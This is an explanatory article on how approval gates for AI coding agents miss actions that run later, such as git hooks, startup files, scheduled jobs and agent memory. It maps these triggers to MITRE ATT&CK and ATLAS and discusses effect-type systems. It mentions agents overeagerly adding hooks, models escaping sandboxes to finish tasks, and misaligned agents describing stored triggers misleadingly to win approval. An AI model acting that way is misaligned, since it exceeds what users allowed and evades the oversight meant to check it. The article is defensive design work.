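# Approving AI agent actions that take effect later: hooks, startup files and other stored triggers

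## How an action can be harmless when approved and harmful later

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools. It reads files, edits code and runs commands in a terminal, using the result of each step to choose the next. Agents that work on someone's computer usually have to pass a check before riskier steps, and the check tends to look at one step at a time. This is reasonable for a step that takes effect immediately, such as deleting a directory. It works badly for a step that leaves something to run later, such as a script that runs on every commit, a scheduled job, or a setting that names a program to launch. Such a step may change one small file and do no immediate harm, because any harm happens after the check, when the script, job or program runs.

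A second program, the harness, sits between the model and the computer. In Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness, which supplies file access, runs shell commands, applies permissions and keeps the loop of steps going. The model only produces output. Some of that output is tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as writing lines to a file. The harness carries out or refuses each request at the approval gate. According to Anthropic's page on permissions, the rules are enforced by the harness rather than the model, so the gate still applies when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

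A person, a set of fixed rules or a classifier can decide whether to approve an agent's action. Fixed rules match the tool and its arguments against patterns, then allow the action, refuse it or ask the user. A classifier is a second model that evaluates the proposed action. Products combine these methods. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, Claude Code has a Manual mode that stops for a person and an auto mode that uses a classifier, and interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode unless the user chooses otherwise. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approval requests go to the user by default, but the user can have them sent to a reviewer agent instead, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

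Approval is shifting towards classifiers because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97%. For the later article, Anthropic had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. More importantly for this section, the danger in that study was visible in the text of the command. An edit that does its harm a week later gives a reviewer less to notice, so neither the testers' refusal rate nor the classifier's block rate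 is a safe guide to how they would handle one.

### Things that wait

Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, saves work in snapshots, or commits. A git hook is a program in a designated directory that Git runs at a set point in its own operation. The pre-commit hook, for example, starts when someone runs the commit command and before Git records anything; Git's manual adds that a hook which exits with an error stops the commit. A pager is a program that shows long output one screen at a time, and command-line tools will start whichever pager their settings name. A startup file is a script that a command shell reads whenever a new session opens. (Claude Code has hooks of its own, handlers that fire at fixed points in the harness's cycle, such as just before a tool runs. "Harness hook" is the safer name for those, since they can be part of the gate itself.)

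Commands stored in hooks, pager settings and startup files are written at one time and run at another. An arming action is one that sets something up to run later, whether or not that is its purpose. The trigger is the later event that makes the stored item run, such as a commit, a login or a build. The arming action's immediate effect is what it changes while it runs, and its deferred effect is what happens when the stored item runs. An arming action can be harmless, as when a developer adds a line to a startup file to get a coloured prompt.

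### The formatter hook

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the formatting in a project because an automated check keeps rejecting it. The agent runs the project's formatter, a program that rewrites code into a consistent layout, and the check passes. The agent then adds a pre-commit hook that runs the formatter before every commit, so that the problem will not come back. The gate allows the edit. Its immediate effect is to add a short executable file to Git's hooks directory. It does not immediately change the code, the tests or the network connections.

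Hours later, with the agent's session closed, the developer commits some unrelated work from an ordinary terminal. Git finds the hook and runs it.

Most developers would welcome a hook that runs a formatter or style check before each commit. Such hooks are so common that Git's sample pre-commit hook is a small formatting check, which rejects lines with trailing whitespace. A gate that blocked every hook would mostly block edits that add hooks like these.

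A hook that reformats files has to add the new versions to the commit, and a lazy way to do so is to stage everything that has changed (in Git, staging a change marks it for inclusion in the next commit). In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested a repository with such a hook, which he describes as a common project convention. A person had approved one exact commit command, and the agent later issued it unaltered while working on a harmless refactoring task, with no hostile text in its context. In 45% of 20 runs, the hook added an edit to a scratch file that the developer had never meant to commit. Wang built the repository for the experiment and does not offer the 45% as an estimate of how often this happens elsewhere, and with only 20 runs the confidence interval stretches from 26% to 66%. The experiment does show that an ordinary hook and an approved command are enough to commit a change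 the developer meant to leave out. If the scratch file had held a password and the developer had then pushed the commit to a public server, the password would have leaked.

A useful hook and a harmful one can differ by a single line, or only in what else the project contains. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the general point with a database reset, which is routine in development and catastrophic in production. Their benchmark, *SABER*, judges agents by the state in which they leave a project, and they criticize earlier benchmarks for treating safety as a property of the instruction alone. The problem is greater for stored actions, because their safety depends on the surroundings at the time of the trigger, which may not exist yet at the time of approval.

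### Time, authority, visibility

Three separate things go wrong between the approval of the formatter hook and the commit that runs it.

The first is a gap in time. The approval gate decides once, and the hook then runs at every commit without another review. The gate checks only the model's tool calls, so a commit that a developer types into a terminal doesn't go through it. If the agent makes the commit, the gate does check it, but the action under review is a plain commit, the kind that approvers readily approve, as in Wang's experiment.

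A stored action can also run with more authority than the agent had when it wrote it. Coding agents often work inside a sandbox, which is an enforced limit on the files, network and processes that a program can reach. By default, Codex has no network access, and on a local machine it can write only to the current workspace. But OpenAI describes the sandbox as a limit on what Codex can do when it executes commands that the model generated, and Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code likewise wraps the tool through which the agent runs shell commands. The developer's own terminal is outside both sandboxes. When the developer commits, a hook that the agent wrote runs as the developer, with access to every other project on the machine, the developer's credentials and a network connection that the agent may not have had.

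The size of this gap depends on who triggers the hook and how tightly the harness restricted the agent. If the agent commits from inside its sandbox, the hook normally inherits the same limits. An agent with no sandbox had little access to gain. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, for example, lists any command the user could run among the things Claude Code can access. Even then, a later run can reach further than an earlier one, for instance if the developer has since logged in to a production system.

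The gap in visibility is harder to define, because the approver saw the full text of the action. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shall We Approve?* that existing approvers judge the text of an action and never its effects. Their main example is a build command that deletes leftover build files in one project but deletes the source code and the whole project history in another, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means. They treat file edits as the easier case, since the call contains the exact changes. An approver can read every line of the new formatter hook, but the edit does not show that Git will execute those lines, when, or with whose permissions. The approver has to know that already from the file's location. The lines probably just call the formatter, whose behaviour depends on configuration stored somewhere else.

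An action that sets up a stored trigger can also run inside a command that appears to do something else. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that got approval to install the dependencies of Vite, a widely used web-development tool. The approval named the exact install command, but the package manager then ran a further step defined by the project, which started a utility for setting up git hooks. In 40 of the 111 pairs of approvals and execution traces studied, the approval's explicit fields left out at least one kind of observed effect. That number fell to 17 after allowing for what each type of command generally does. The study stops following a workflow when it finishes, falls idle or reaches another approval, so 40 is better read as a minimum for deferred effects, since a hook that fires the next day would not be counted.

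Visibility is also a problem for actions that take effect immediately, as the build command shows, while time and authority become problems only when an action is stored to run later. Distinguishing the three is useful because a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. If the harness asked for approval again at each commit, the decision would come at the right time, but an approver who saw only the commit command would learn nothing new. If the approver fully understood the hook when it was written, that understanding would be out of date once somebody changed the formatter's configuration. A sandbox around the hook limits the damage but doesn't solve the visibility or timing problem.

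Relying on the developer to review an agent's edits afterwards is reasonable for source files, but it does not work for a hook in Git's own directory, because Git does not track that directory's contents and the new file appears in no list of changes. In March 2026, Anthropic explained that edits inside the project could skip the classifier because version control makes them reviewable. Claude Code and Codex both now treat writes to Git's directory more strictly than ordinary edits. Some projects keep their hook settings in a tracked file instead, where a reviewer can see the change, but the hook will already have run unless the reviewer looks before the first commit.

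### Why an agent would do it

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could explain the formatter hook.

The most likely reason for an agent to set up a harmful trigger is overeagerness. The agent understands the goal but goes past what the user would approve. For example, a user asks it to fix the formatting once, and it adds a hook that changes how every future commit behaves. An agent can also make an honest mistake about how far its action reaches. A Git setting can point several repositories at one shared hooks directory, and an agent that misses this installs its hook for all of them. Under prompt injection, the agent adds a hook because it follows instructions that someone planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own, and code that runs after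 the check has ended, with more authority than the agent had, could serve that goal.

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment of this kind in practice, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* discusses later incidents in evaluations of models' hacking skills. Anthropic considers these evaluations unusually likely to bring out such behaviour because they reward persistence in working around obstacles. The categories also overlap. In May 2026, Anthropic classed every harmful action that no one asked for as model misbehaviour. Its examples include Claude models that escaped a sandbox to finish a task, which could be classed as overeagerness or as something worse. Anthropic thinks more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid, which is a reason for concern about stored actions.

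For the three gaps, though, the agent's reasons make no difference. Git runs a hook because of where the file is. Whatever the agent intended, the check has already finished and the developer's terminal is outside the sandbox. Wang assumes no attacker and no misbehaving model in his study. Zhang and colleagues consider cases where an adversary controls the file that the toolchain expands and cases where none does, and they find the same failure of coverage in both. They add that the same chain of effects follows when a person types the command.

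An agent's reasons for writing a hook affect how far an approver can trust its description of it. An overeager or mistaken agent will probably describe the hook honestly, if incompletely, and that description is useful. An agent under someone else's control, or with its own agenda, may describe it in whatever way gets it approved. An approver cannot know in advance which kind of agent wrote the hook. For this reason, Anthropic's classifier, as described in March, received only the user's messages and the tool calls, not the agent's own messages.

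Wu and colleagues used 682 tasks from SABER, of which 64 concern persistence, the security term for a foothold that survives restarts or new sessions. In 35 of these, injected instructions mislead the agent, and in another 25 the user asks outright for something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous. Only 4 start from a reasonable request and test whether the agent goes wrong by itself, as it did with the formatter hook, so these tasks give a builder little evidence about such cases.

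## Listing what can run later

Only its location marks the formatter hook as something that will run, so anyone building a gate for stored actions needs a list of the places where something written now can run later. Network defenders have kept such a list for years, because intruders who want their access to survive a restart use the same startup files and schedulers that developers use to set up their terminals and run nightly backups.

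### How ATT&CK is built

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organization. It groups the methods by tactic, which is the attacker's goal. Under each tactic are techniques for reaching that goal, many of which are divided into sub-techniques. Every entry has an identifier, such as T1546 for the technique Event Triggered Execution and T1546.004 for its sub-technique on changes to a shell's configuration. An entry's page describes the method, lists mitigations and the malware and groups that have used it, and links to advice on detection. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 came out on October 13, 2026, and its Enterprise part, which covers company computers and cloud services, contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

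Persistence is the most useful tactic for an inventory. MITRE defines it as the techniques that adversaries use to keep access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". Because the definition is about access, it only partly matches the set of things that run later. An intruder who creates a new user account, or adds a login key to an existing one, has achieved persistence without leaving anything to run. An agent would need approval to do either, but the approver would be asking who can get in later. Conversely, a formatter hook that commits the wrong file runs later but isn't persistence, because it gives nobody access.

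MITRE also moves techniques between tactics. Persistence had 23 techniques in January 2026 and has 22 in version 20. One of the 23 was Hijack Execution Flow (T1574), which covers ways to make a system load the wrong program or library. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study guide to version 20, lists it under Execution and Stealth instead. Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677), which covers tampering with automated build systems, is also under Execution, so a builder who copied only the Persistence column would miss both techniques.

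ATT&CK technique names also change. T1176 is now called Software Extensions, but an older copy of the list from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has it as Browser Extensions. An inventory that borrows from ATT&CK should record each technique's identifier and the ATT&CK version it came from.

### Triggers in the operating system

Event Triggered Execution (T1546) is the family closest to a trigger, and it has 18 sub-techniques. A computer can run a stored program when someone opens a certain type of file, plugs in a device, starts the Python interpreter or leaves the computer idle until the screensaver starts. Cloud services can also run stored functions in response to cloud events.

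Coding agents are most likely to encounter this family through shell configuration. MITRE's *Event Triggered Execution* describes shell scripts that run when a user opens a terminal or a new tab, or connects remotely, and a few that run when the session ends. Developers use them to set environment variables (named values that programs read when they start) and to define short names for long commands. MITRE lists six examples of abuse, counting groups, campaigns and malware together.

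A shell runs its startup files with the privileges of whoever opened the session. MITRE writes that these scripts run at the permission level of their directory, but that level is a better guide to who can edit them than to what they can do. A system-wide startup file usually takes administrator rights to change, but every user's shell runs it, so it has ordinary privileges when an ordinary user logs in and full control when an administrator does. Other triggers in the family can raise privileges more directly. MITRE's *Event Triggered Execution* (2020), which covers the whole technique, warns that the account that runs the stored content may be a system or service account with higher permissions than the account that wrote it.

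Three techniques cover what runs when a machine starts or a user logs in. Boot or Logon Autostart Execution (T1547) has 14 sub-techniques, mostly for special folders and settings that name programs to launch. Boot or Logon Initialization Scripts (T1037) has 5 sub-techniques for scripts that the system runs at startup or login. Create or Modify System Process (T1543) also has 5 and covers services, the background programs that an operating system starts and keeps running.

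Privileges vary widely within these techniques. A program in a Windows startup folder runs as the user who logs in. On a Mac, a launch agent starts when a user logs in, while a launch daemon starts before anyone has logged in, runs for every user and requires elevated privileges to install. A logon script that a company assigns over its network may run on many computers at once. An approver therefore needs to know an item's privileges and which users and computers it affects, as well as that it runs at startup.

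MITRE's *Boot or Logon Autostart Execution* states that preventive controls don't easily stop the abuse of autostart settings, because the technique relies on features of the system. MITRE's *Boot or Logon Initialization Scripts* recommends allowing only specific administrators to write to logon scripts. This helps protect system-wide files, but an agent working under a developer's account usually can't change those anyway. It gives less protection to the developer's own startup files, because the agent runs as the user who owns them.

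Scheduled Task/Job (T1053) covers content that runs at a set time or interval. Its five sub-techniques are the at utility, cron, the Windows Task Scheduler, systemd timers, and jobs on systems that manage containers (packaged programs with their own files and settings). A scheduled job runs without further action from anyone, whereas a git hook needs a trigger such as a commit. An agent with credentials for another machine can also schedule jobs there.

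Software Extensions (T1176) has two sub-techniques, one for web browser extensions and one for code editor extensions. An editor extension might check code for mistakes, complete it as the developer types, or connect the editor to Git. MITRE's *Software Extensions* (2018) notes that extensions often inherit the permissions of the application that hosts them, and that they are hard to detect because people trust them at installation and they blend into ordinary work. Extensions also commonly update themselves, so the version that runs next month may differ from the one an approver looked at.

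### Triggers in developer tools

ATT&CK covers the tools that coding agents use all day much less thoroughly. None of the 18 sub-techniques of Event Triggered Execution is a git hook or a pager setting, though both are ordinary features that the tools' manuals describe. Zhang and colleagues collected what they call expansion points from the documentation of several tools, including the package manager npm, the container system Docker, Git and the editor VS Code. An expansion point is a place where one command starts further behaviour that a project file, a dependency or a configuration file selects.

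Package install scripts are a common example. A package manager downloads code that a project depends on and may then run scripts that came with it, for instance to compile part of it for the local machine. ATT&CK has a related entry, Installer Packages (T1546.016), for operating-system installers, whose scripts may inherit elevated permissions. Some package managers have become stricter; according to Zhang and colleagues, version 10 of pnpm runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project's build settings permit them. An inventory for such a project has to include the build settings as well as the scripts, because editing the settings can change what runs at the next installation.

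Build files determine what happens when someone builds the project. Zhang and colleagues kept one build command fixed and changed only the script it ran, so that one version worked locally and the other fetched something from the network. Similarly, a test runner typically loads every test file it finds, and any top-level code in a file runs as the file loads, before any test runs.

An editor task is a named command stored in a project. Developers can start it from a menu, and some editors can also run it when the project opens. Per-directory environment files set the variables a project needs, and some tools load them as soon as a shell enters the folder. A pager setting is one of a wider class of settings whose value is a program to run, and it is easy to overlook in a long configuration file. An inventory should list such settings by name, because the rest of the file may be mostly harmless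 preferences.

A continuous integration (CI) workflow is a project file containing instructions for a server to build, test or release the code, typically whenever someone pushes a change. The server may have credentials that the developer's laptop lacks, such as those needed to publish a new version. Unlike a hook in Git's own directory, a workflow file appears in the list of changes, but whether anyone reviews it before the first run depends on how the project has set up its server.

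The inventory needs a limit, because nearly everything a coding agent writes is meant to run at some point, and a gate that treated every source file as a stored trigger would constantly stop the agent. One workable boundary is whether the person who causes the event would expect it to run that file. Developers who start an application expect its code to run, but they may not know that committing, entering a folder or reading a long log can start another program. Build and test files fall in between, since people expect a build to run something but rarely know everything that it runs. These files probably need a lighter check than hooks do, but a closer one when a change makes them call a new program or connect to a new place.

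### The agent's own stored state

Agents introduce kinds of triggers that older inventories don't list, because a harness saves material from one session and loads it into the next. An instruction file contains standing guidance, such as a project's naming conventions, which the harness gives to the model when a session begins. Memory consists of notes that an agent keeps for later sessions. A skill is a stored set of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it.

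Text of this kind takes effect only if a model reads it and acts on it, so its effect is less certain than a git hook's. The model's later actions also go through the approval gate again, as long as the harness is still checking them. But the approver may not know that a note prompted the action, and the agent may rely on the note without checking it. Suppose an agent records that it can safely reset the test database at any time. The note is true when the agent writes it, but it becomes dangerous if someone later points the tests at real data. Memory is worth including in the inventory because mistakes like this can happen without any attack.

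Tool-server configuration is closer to an ordinary trigger. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to services such as a documentation search. A configuration file specifies whether the harness starts a local program or contacts a remote server. Zhang and colleagues examined two agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code, that each called a documentation tool through MCP. The record of the call included the tool's name but not the network connection it used. That connection was listed in a 123-byte configuration file, which anyone could have read before the call.

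Settings that control the gate also belong in the inventory, because editing them can change how the harness checks the next session. Claude Code reads its starting permission mode from settings files, and a project's file overrides the user's. However, a project's file cannot start a session in the riskiest modes, which are auto mode and the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Each mode also has its own rule for writes to protected paths, which are files and directories where edits are treated more strictly than elsewhere.

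Scheduled runs start an agent at a set time, possibly with nobody watching. Anthropic's documentation mentions cloud sessions started by a scheduled task. When recent versions of Claude Code run from the command line without a conversation, they start in Manual mode unless someone has chosen another mode, and the harness denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or program approves it. Anyone approving a scheduled run should therefore check the rules it will run under as well as its prompt, because those rules may be the only check when it runs.

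MITRE catalogues attacks that involve AI separately, in *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Its Persistence tactic (AML.TA0006) has nearly the same definition as ATT&CK's. The description lists poisoned training data and manipulated models as typical things an attacker leaves behind, which reflects the catalogue's origins in attacks on machine learning. The entries about agents are more recent, and MITRE developed the first of them in 2025 with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents. Zenity counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques in that release.

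Two of the 14 directly concern stored state. AI Agent Context Poisoning has sub-techniques for an agent's memory and for conversation threads, and Modify AI Agent Configuration covers changes to the settings that shape an agent's later behaviour. Together they cover memory and, read broadly, instruction files, skills and tool-server configuration. Scheduled runs fit better under ATT&CK's Scheduled Task/Job. ATT&CK has also begun to cover AI. Rees lists direct and indirect prompt injection (T1699 and T1698) among the new techniques in version 20, both under Execution.

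### The classes in one table

The identifiers in this table come from ATT&CK, and classes without one come from developer tools or agents. The privileges listed are typical and may differ on a particular machine.

| Class | Event that fires it | Whose privileges it runs with | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell startup and logout files (T1546.004) | A user opens or closes a shell session | The user who opened the session | Setting variables, defining shortcuts |
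| Other event triggers (T1546) | Someone opens a file type, plugs in a device or starts an interpreter | The account that handles the event, sometimes a system account | Choosing default programs, configuring hardware |
| Boot and logon autostart items and scripts (T1547, T1037) | The machine starts or a user logs in | The user for most logon items, a system account for most boot items | Opening everyday applications, preparing a workstation |
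| Services and background processes (T1543) | The machine starts, a user logs in or another program asks for the service | The account set for the service | Software updates, databases |
| Scheduled tasks (T1053) | A set time or interval | The account set for the task | Backups, clean-up |
| Browser and editor extensions (T1176) | The host application starts or uses the extension | The host application's user | Code checking, completion |
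| Git hooks | A Git operation, such as a commit | Whoever runs Git | Formatting and style checks |
| Pager and similar program settings | A tool needs to show output or call a helper | Whoever runs the tool | Reading long output comfortably |
| Package install scripts | Someone installs or updates a package | Whoever runs the package manager | Compiling code for the local machine |
| Build and test files | Someone builds or tests the project | Whoever starts the build, or the CI server's account | Building and testing |
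| Editor tasks | A developer starts the task or, in some editors, opens the project | The editor's user | Shortcuts for common commands |
| Per-directory environment files | A shell enters the folder | The shell's user | Project-specific variables |
| CI workflows (T1677 covers tampering) | A push, a proposed change or a timetable | The CI server's account, with any credentials the project gives it | Testing and releasing software |
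| Agent instruction files and memory | The harness loads them, or the agent looks them up | The agent's permissions in the later session | Project conventions, lessons from earlier work |
| Agent skills | The user calls the skill, or the agent finds that it fits the task | The agent's permissions in the later session | Repeatable procedures |
| Tool-server configuration | A session connects to the server, or the agent calls its tool | The user for a local server, a remote account for a remote one | Access to documentation or databases |
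| Scheduled agent runs | A set time or interval | The account and permission rules set for the run | Routine reports and maintenance |

In most rows, the privileges belong to whoever causes the event, so the formatter hook's gap in authority appears in almost every class. Most of these features exist because of their legitimate uses.

### What an attack catalogue leaves out

ATT&CK is a good starting list but would make a bad set of rules, because MITRE builds it from reports of attacks and so can omit common, well-documented mechanisms such as Git hooks. It can also be slow to add mechanisms, as the late addition of editor extensions to T1176 suggests. ATLAS requires less evidence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the ATLAS release notes, define three levels of maturity: Feasible techniques have worked in research, Demonstrated techniques have worked in a realistic demonstration or a mock attack,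 and Realized techniques have been used by an attacker in a real incident. Someone building an approval system has little reason to wait until a technique is Realized, because a trigger works the same way whether or not an attacker has used it.

More seriously, the catalogue omits accidents. It describes what adversaries may do, and an overeager agent is not an adversary. A scheduled clean-up job that deletes the wrong folder a week later would match the entry for scheduled tasks, but MITRE would have no reason to record it because nobody attacked anything. The reports on which ATT&CK depends therefore contain almost no examples of overeagerness, the most likely source of a harmful trigger.

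Harmless actions can also match the catalogue. MITRE notes in its entry on launch agents that people often install them for updates and other developer tasks. ATLAS even lists reading journals and conference proceedings as a technique, because an attacker might do this to learn how a target uses AI. Blocking an agent for looking up a paper would be unreasonable. Blocking every edit to a shell startup file is easier to justify, but users who meet too many pointless blocks will look for a way to turn the gate off.

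Counting how many ATT&CK entries an edit matches doesn't help much either. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped a year of AI-assisted attacks onto ATT&CK and found patterns that challenge the common assumption that an attacker's range of techniques shows how dangerous the attacker is. They studied attackers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to single actions, but it is a reason to be wary of scoring an edit's risk by the number of entries it matches. A legitimate nightly backup, for example, may use a scheduled task, a stored credential and a remote server.

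The catalogue is most useful for deciding which actions need a closer look. To get a complete list, a builder also has to identify the tools installed on the machine and check each one's documentation for events that make the tool run stored content and settings that name a program. The list will differ between a web developer's laptop and a database server. It will also go out of date, because a file that no program reads today becomes a trigger when someone installs a tool that reads it.

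### What detection guidance adds

After the fact, defenders similarly have to pick out the few harmful changes to startup files from many ordinary ones. In October 2025, MITRE replaced the detection advice on its ATT&CK technique pages with more structured detection strategies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Each strategy describes what to look for and includes analytics, which contain the detection logic for a particular platform. Version 20 of ATT&CK has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for Enterprise.

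MITRE's *Detect Shell Configuration Modification for Persistence via Event-Triggered Execution* (2025) combines two signals, a change to a startup or logout file and then an unusual process or network connection when someone next opens a shell. Defenders can adjust which files count as sensitive, which users to watch and how soon after the shell starts an event must occur to look suspicious. The strategies for autostart settings and software extensions also combine a change with odd behaviour afterwards.

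A builder can reuse the file patterns to start the inventory, and the option to watch particular accounts is a reminder that the same edit matters more for an administrator than for an ordinary user. Published rules also show which programs normally write to these files. *Shell Configuration Creation or Modification*, a detection rule from the security-software company Elastic, exempts a long list of routine writers, including package managers. These exemptions are in effect a record of false alarms, so they show roughly what a strict gate would stop by mistake. A builder shouldn't copy them all into a gate, though, because an agent can also start a package manager, and the approver has to consider whether the user wanted the result.

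MITRE's detection strategies rarely rely on the write alone. They also use evidence of what runs afterward, which is available to a monitoring system but not to an approval gate at the moment of writing. Approval therefore has to be based on a prediction of the later run. The inventory can supply the event that triggers the stored item and the account it runs under, but what the item will do depends on its contents and on everything those contents call.

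## Describing an action by its effects, including later ones

Programming-language researchers in the 1980s also needed to know what stored code would do before it ran. A program can define a function in one place, store it, and call it somewhere else. The function changes nothing until it is called, but it may then change a lot, and a compiler must have this information to rearrange the program. The researchers recorded the later effect in the function's type, so that the information stays with the function.

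### Latent effects

A type describes the value a piece of code produces, such as a number or a line of text. An effect describes what the code does besides producing that value, such as reading or changing stored data. An effect system works out both before the program runs. In *The Marriage of Effects and Monads*, Wadler and Thiemann (2003) point out that Java contains a simple effect system, in which each method lists the exceptions, or error conditions, it might raise.

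They credit the general approach to *Integrating Functional and Imperative Programming* (Gifford and Lucassen, 1986), which sorted effects into a small, fixed set of classes. *Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987), a doctoral thesis at MIT, replaced the classes with pairs. Each pair combines a kind of effect (allocating, reading or writing) with a region, which is a set of memory locations that the programmer has chosen to group together. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) then presented types, effects and regions as three parts of one system.

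The original purpose was speed, not security. Two pieces of code can safely run at the same time if neither writes to memory that the other reads or writes. A compiler has difficulty establishing this when a program can store functions in data structures or pass them to other functions, because it can't tell in advance which function a given call will run. The methods Lucassen surveyed all needed a map of which functions call which. He avoided this by including in each function's type a latent effect, which is a description of what the function may do when called. The compiler can then check a call using only the function's type, wherever the function came from.

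The two most important rules are given below in a notation close to Wadler and Thiemann's. "e : B ! σ" means that the expression e produces a value of type B and has at most the effects in the set σ. The empty set ∅ means no effects. A function from A to B with latent effect σ has the type "A –σ→ B", and "λx. e" is the function that takes x and evaluates e.

```
Defining:  if     e : B ! σ   (whenever x has type A)
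           then   (λx. e) : A –σ→ B  !  ∅

Calling:   if     f : A –σ→ B  !  σ₁    and    a : A  !  σ₂
           then   f(a) : B  !  σ₁ ∪ σ₂ ∪ σ
```

Defining a function has no effect of its own. The function's type records the effect σ of the body on its arrow, and that effect isn't counted until the function is called. The call's effects come from working out which function to call (σ₁), working out the argument (σ₂), and running the body (σ).

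Here is a three-line example, in which log and draft are two places in memory, each in its own region.

```
1  let save  = λx. write(log, x)
2  let later = save
3  later(read(draft))
```

Line 1 has no effect, but the body of save would write to the log when called, so save has the type Text –{write log}→ Unit, where Unit means that it returns no result. Line 2 gives the function a second name, "later", which has the same type, including the latent effect. This line has no effect either. Line 3 calls the function. Looking up "later" has no effect (∅), evaluating the argument has the effect {read draft}, and running the body has the latent effect {write log}, so the whole line has the effect {read draft, write log}.

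Line 3 writes to the log, but a reader couldn't tell from that line alone because the word "log" doesn't appear in it. The type connects it to line 1, which has no visible effect when it runs.

### The formatter hook as a stored function

Writing the formatter hook resembles defining a function, and committing resembles calling it. A gate that checks only the edit's immediate changes is like a checker that records the ∅ for line 1 and discards the arrow. The developer's later plain commit command corresponds to line 3, and its text doesn't mention the formatter.

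The edit does have an immediate effect, because it creates a file. A closer counterpart in Lucassen's language is storing a function in memory. This has a write effect on the location's region, while the function's latent effect remains in the type of the location's contents. Every location also has a declared type, and the compiler rejects any function whose latent effect exceeds what that type permits. Git's hooks directory has no such check, so Git will run any executable file there with the right name, whatever the file does.

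The comparison is useful as an explanation, but a latent effect would be an incomplete description of a hook. A latent effect doesn't include the event that causes the call or how often that event happens. It is also the same whoever makes the call, although a hook run from the developer's terminal can reach much more than one run from the agent's sandbox. And it goes out of date when somebody changes the formatter's configuration.

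An approver therefore needs to know the trigger and the account as well as the effects. For the formatter hook, the immediate effect is one new executable file, and this is the only part of the description that can be determined from the edit alone. The trigger is every commit in this repository, the deferred effect is to rewrite source files and add them to the commit, and the account is that of whoever commits. Listing the files the hook depends on also helps, because an edit to any of them can make the rest of the description wrong.

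### Keeping the agent inside a checked language

The most thorough way to use effects is to have agents, or the programs that control them, run in a language that tracks effects. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a language for agent systems. One motivation is that an operation's name can be a poor guide to its effects. The paper cites a user of the coding assistant aider who reported that an option for showing changes modified files. It also cites a Codex sub-agent that was assigned a read-only review but saved an unrelated image outside the repository. The repository was unchanged, so checking its contents would not have revealed the image.

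A function's type in ETAS has two latent descriptions. One lists the escaping effects, which are the external operations that may reach the function's caller. The other is a request summary, which covers the operations the function may ask for and in what order, including operations that other code intercepts on the way.

The two descriptions differ in a dry run. In the main example, a reviewer agent proposes a patch, a person approves it, and the program then requests a write to the repository. For a dry run, the developer installs a handler, which is code that answers the write request without changing any files, so the write no longer escapes. If the rules covered only escaping effects, someone could add a write to the reviewer agent, which is only supposed to read, and pass the check by wrapping that write in the dry-run handler. Tan and colleagues keep the intercepted request in the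 summary, so the read-only rule still catches it.

The compiler compares each summary with the rules. For example, a rule might require a request for approval, g, before any write, w. The compiler accepts a program that performs g and then perhaps w, because it satisfies the rule on every path, and rejects one that always performs w before g, because it breaks the rule on every path. If a program might satisfy or break the rule depending on something known only at run time, the compiler lets it through with a residual monitor, a small state machine that follows the requests in order and stops the first one that would break the rule.

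This rule allows any number of writes after a single request for approval, whatever the person answered. In the example, an ordinary conditional in the program checks the answer, and the host (the trusted software that carries out external operations) checks that the consent covers this particular patch.

Tan and colleagues proved that a program's requests stay within its summary and that the external operations it completes stay within its escaping effects. They also proved that no run breaks a rule that the compiler has either proved or left to a monitor. The proofs assume that every external operation goes through the host's checks, a property called complete mediation.

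Their tests of these safety checks were small. They ran part of a coding agent through ten scenarios with scripted model replies, and all ten ended as expected, four by finishing and six by refusing at the right point. They also gave the compiler six short test programs. It accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four they had deliberately broken. This is decent evidence that the compiler works as designed, but two valid programs are too few to estimate how often it would wrongly block valid programs in everyday development.

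A "persistent request summary" keeps a request after a handler has dealt with it. Security readers could confuse this with persistence in the sense of a lasting foothold, which is unrelated. If an ETAS program wrote a git hook, its summary would include the write. But Git would later start the hook from outside the host, so the assumption of complete mediation would fail when the deferred effect happened.

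*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that tracks resources instead of operations. A capability is a value that grants access to a resource, such as a file or a network connection, and code without that value can't use the resource. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3, and the compiler lists in each value's type the capabilities that the value may hold. A function that takes text and writes it to the file f has the type String –{f}→ Unit. This looks very much like a latent effect, but it names the resource the function can use, not what the function will do with it.

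A function whose list is empty is pure, meaning it can't write to a file or send anything over the network. TACIT wraps confidential documents in a container that accepts only pure functions. The agent's code can compare two confidential contracts and summarize the differences, but the compiler rejects any version that would also send the text somewhere.

Capability tracking also prevents one kind of delayed action. A harness can give a program access to a folder for the duration of one block of code. If the block tries to return a function that would read from the folder after that access ends, the compiler rejects the program before anything runs, because the function's type would have to refer to a capability that no longer exists. So within the language, an agent can't save a temporary permission for later use.

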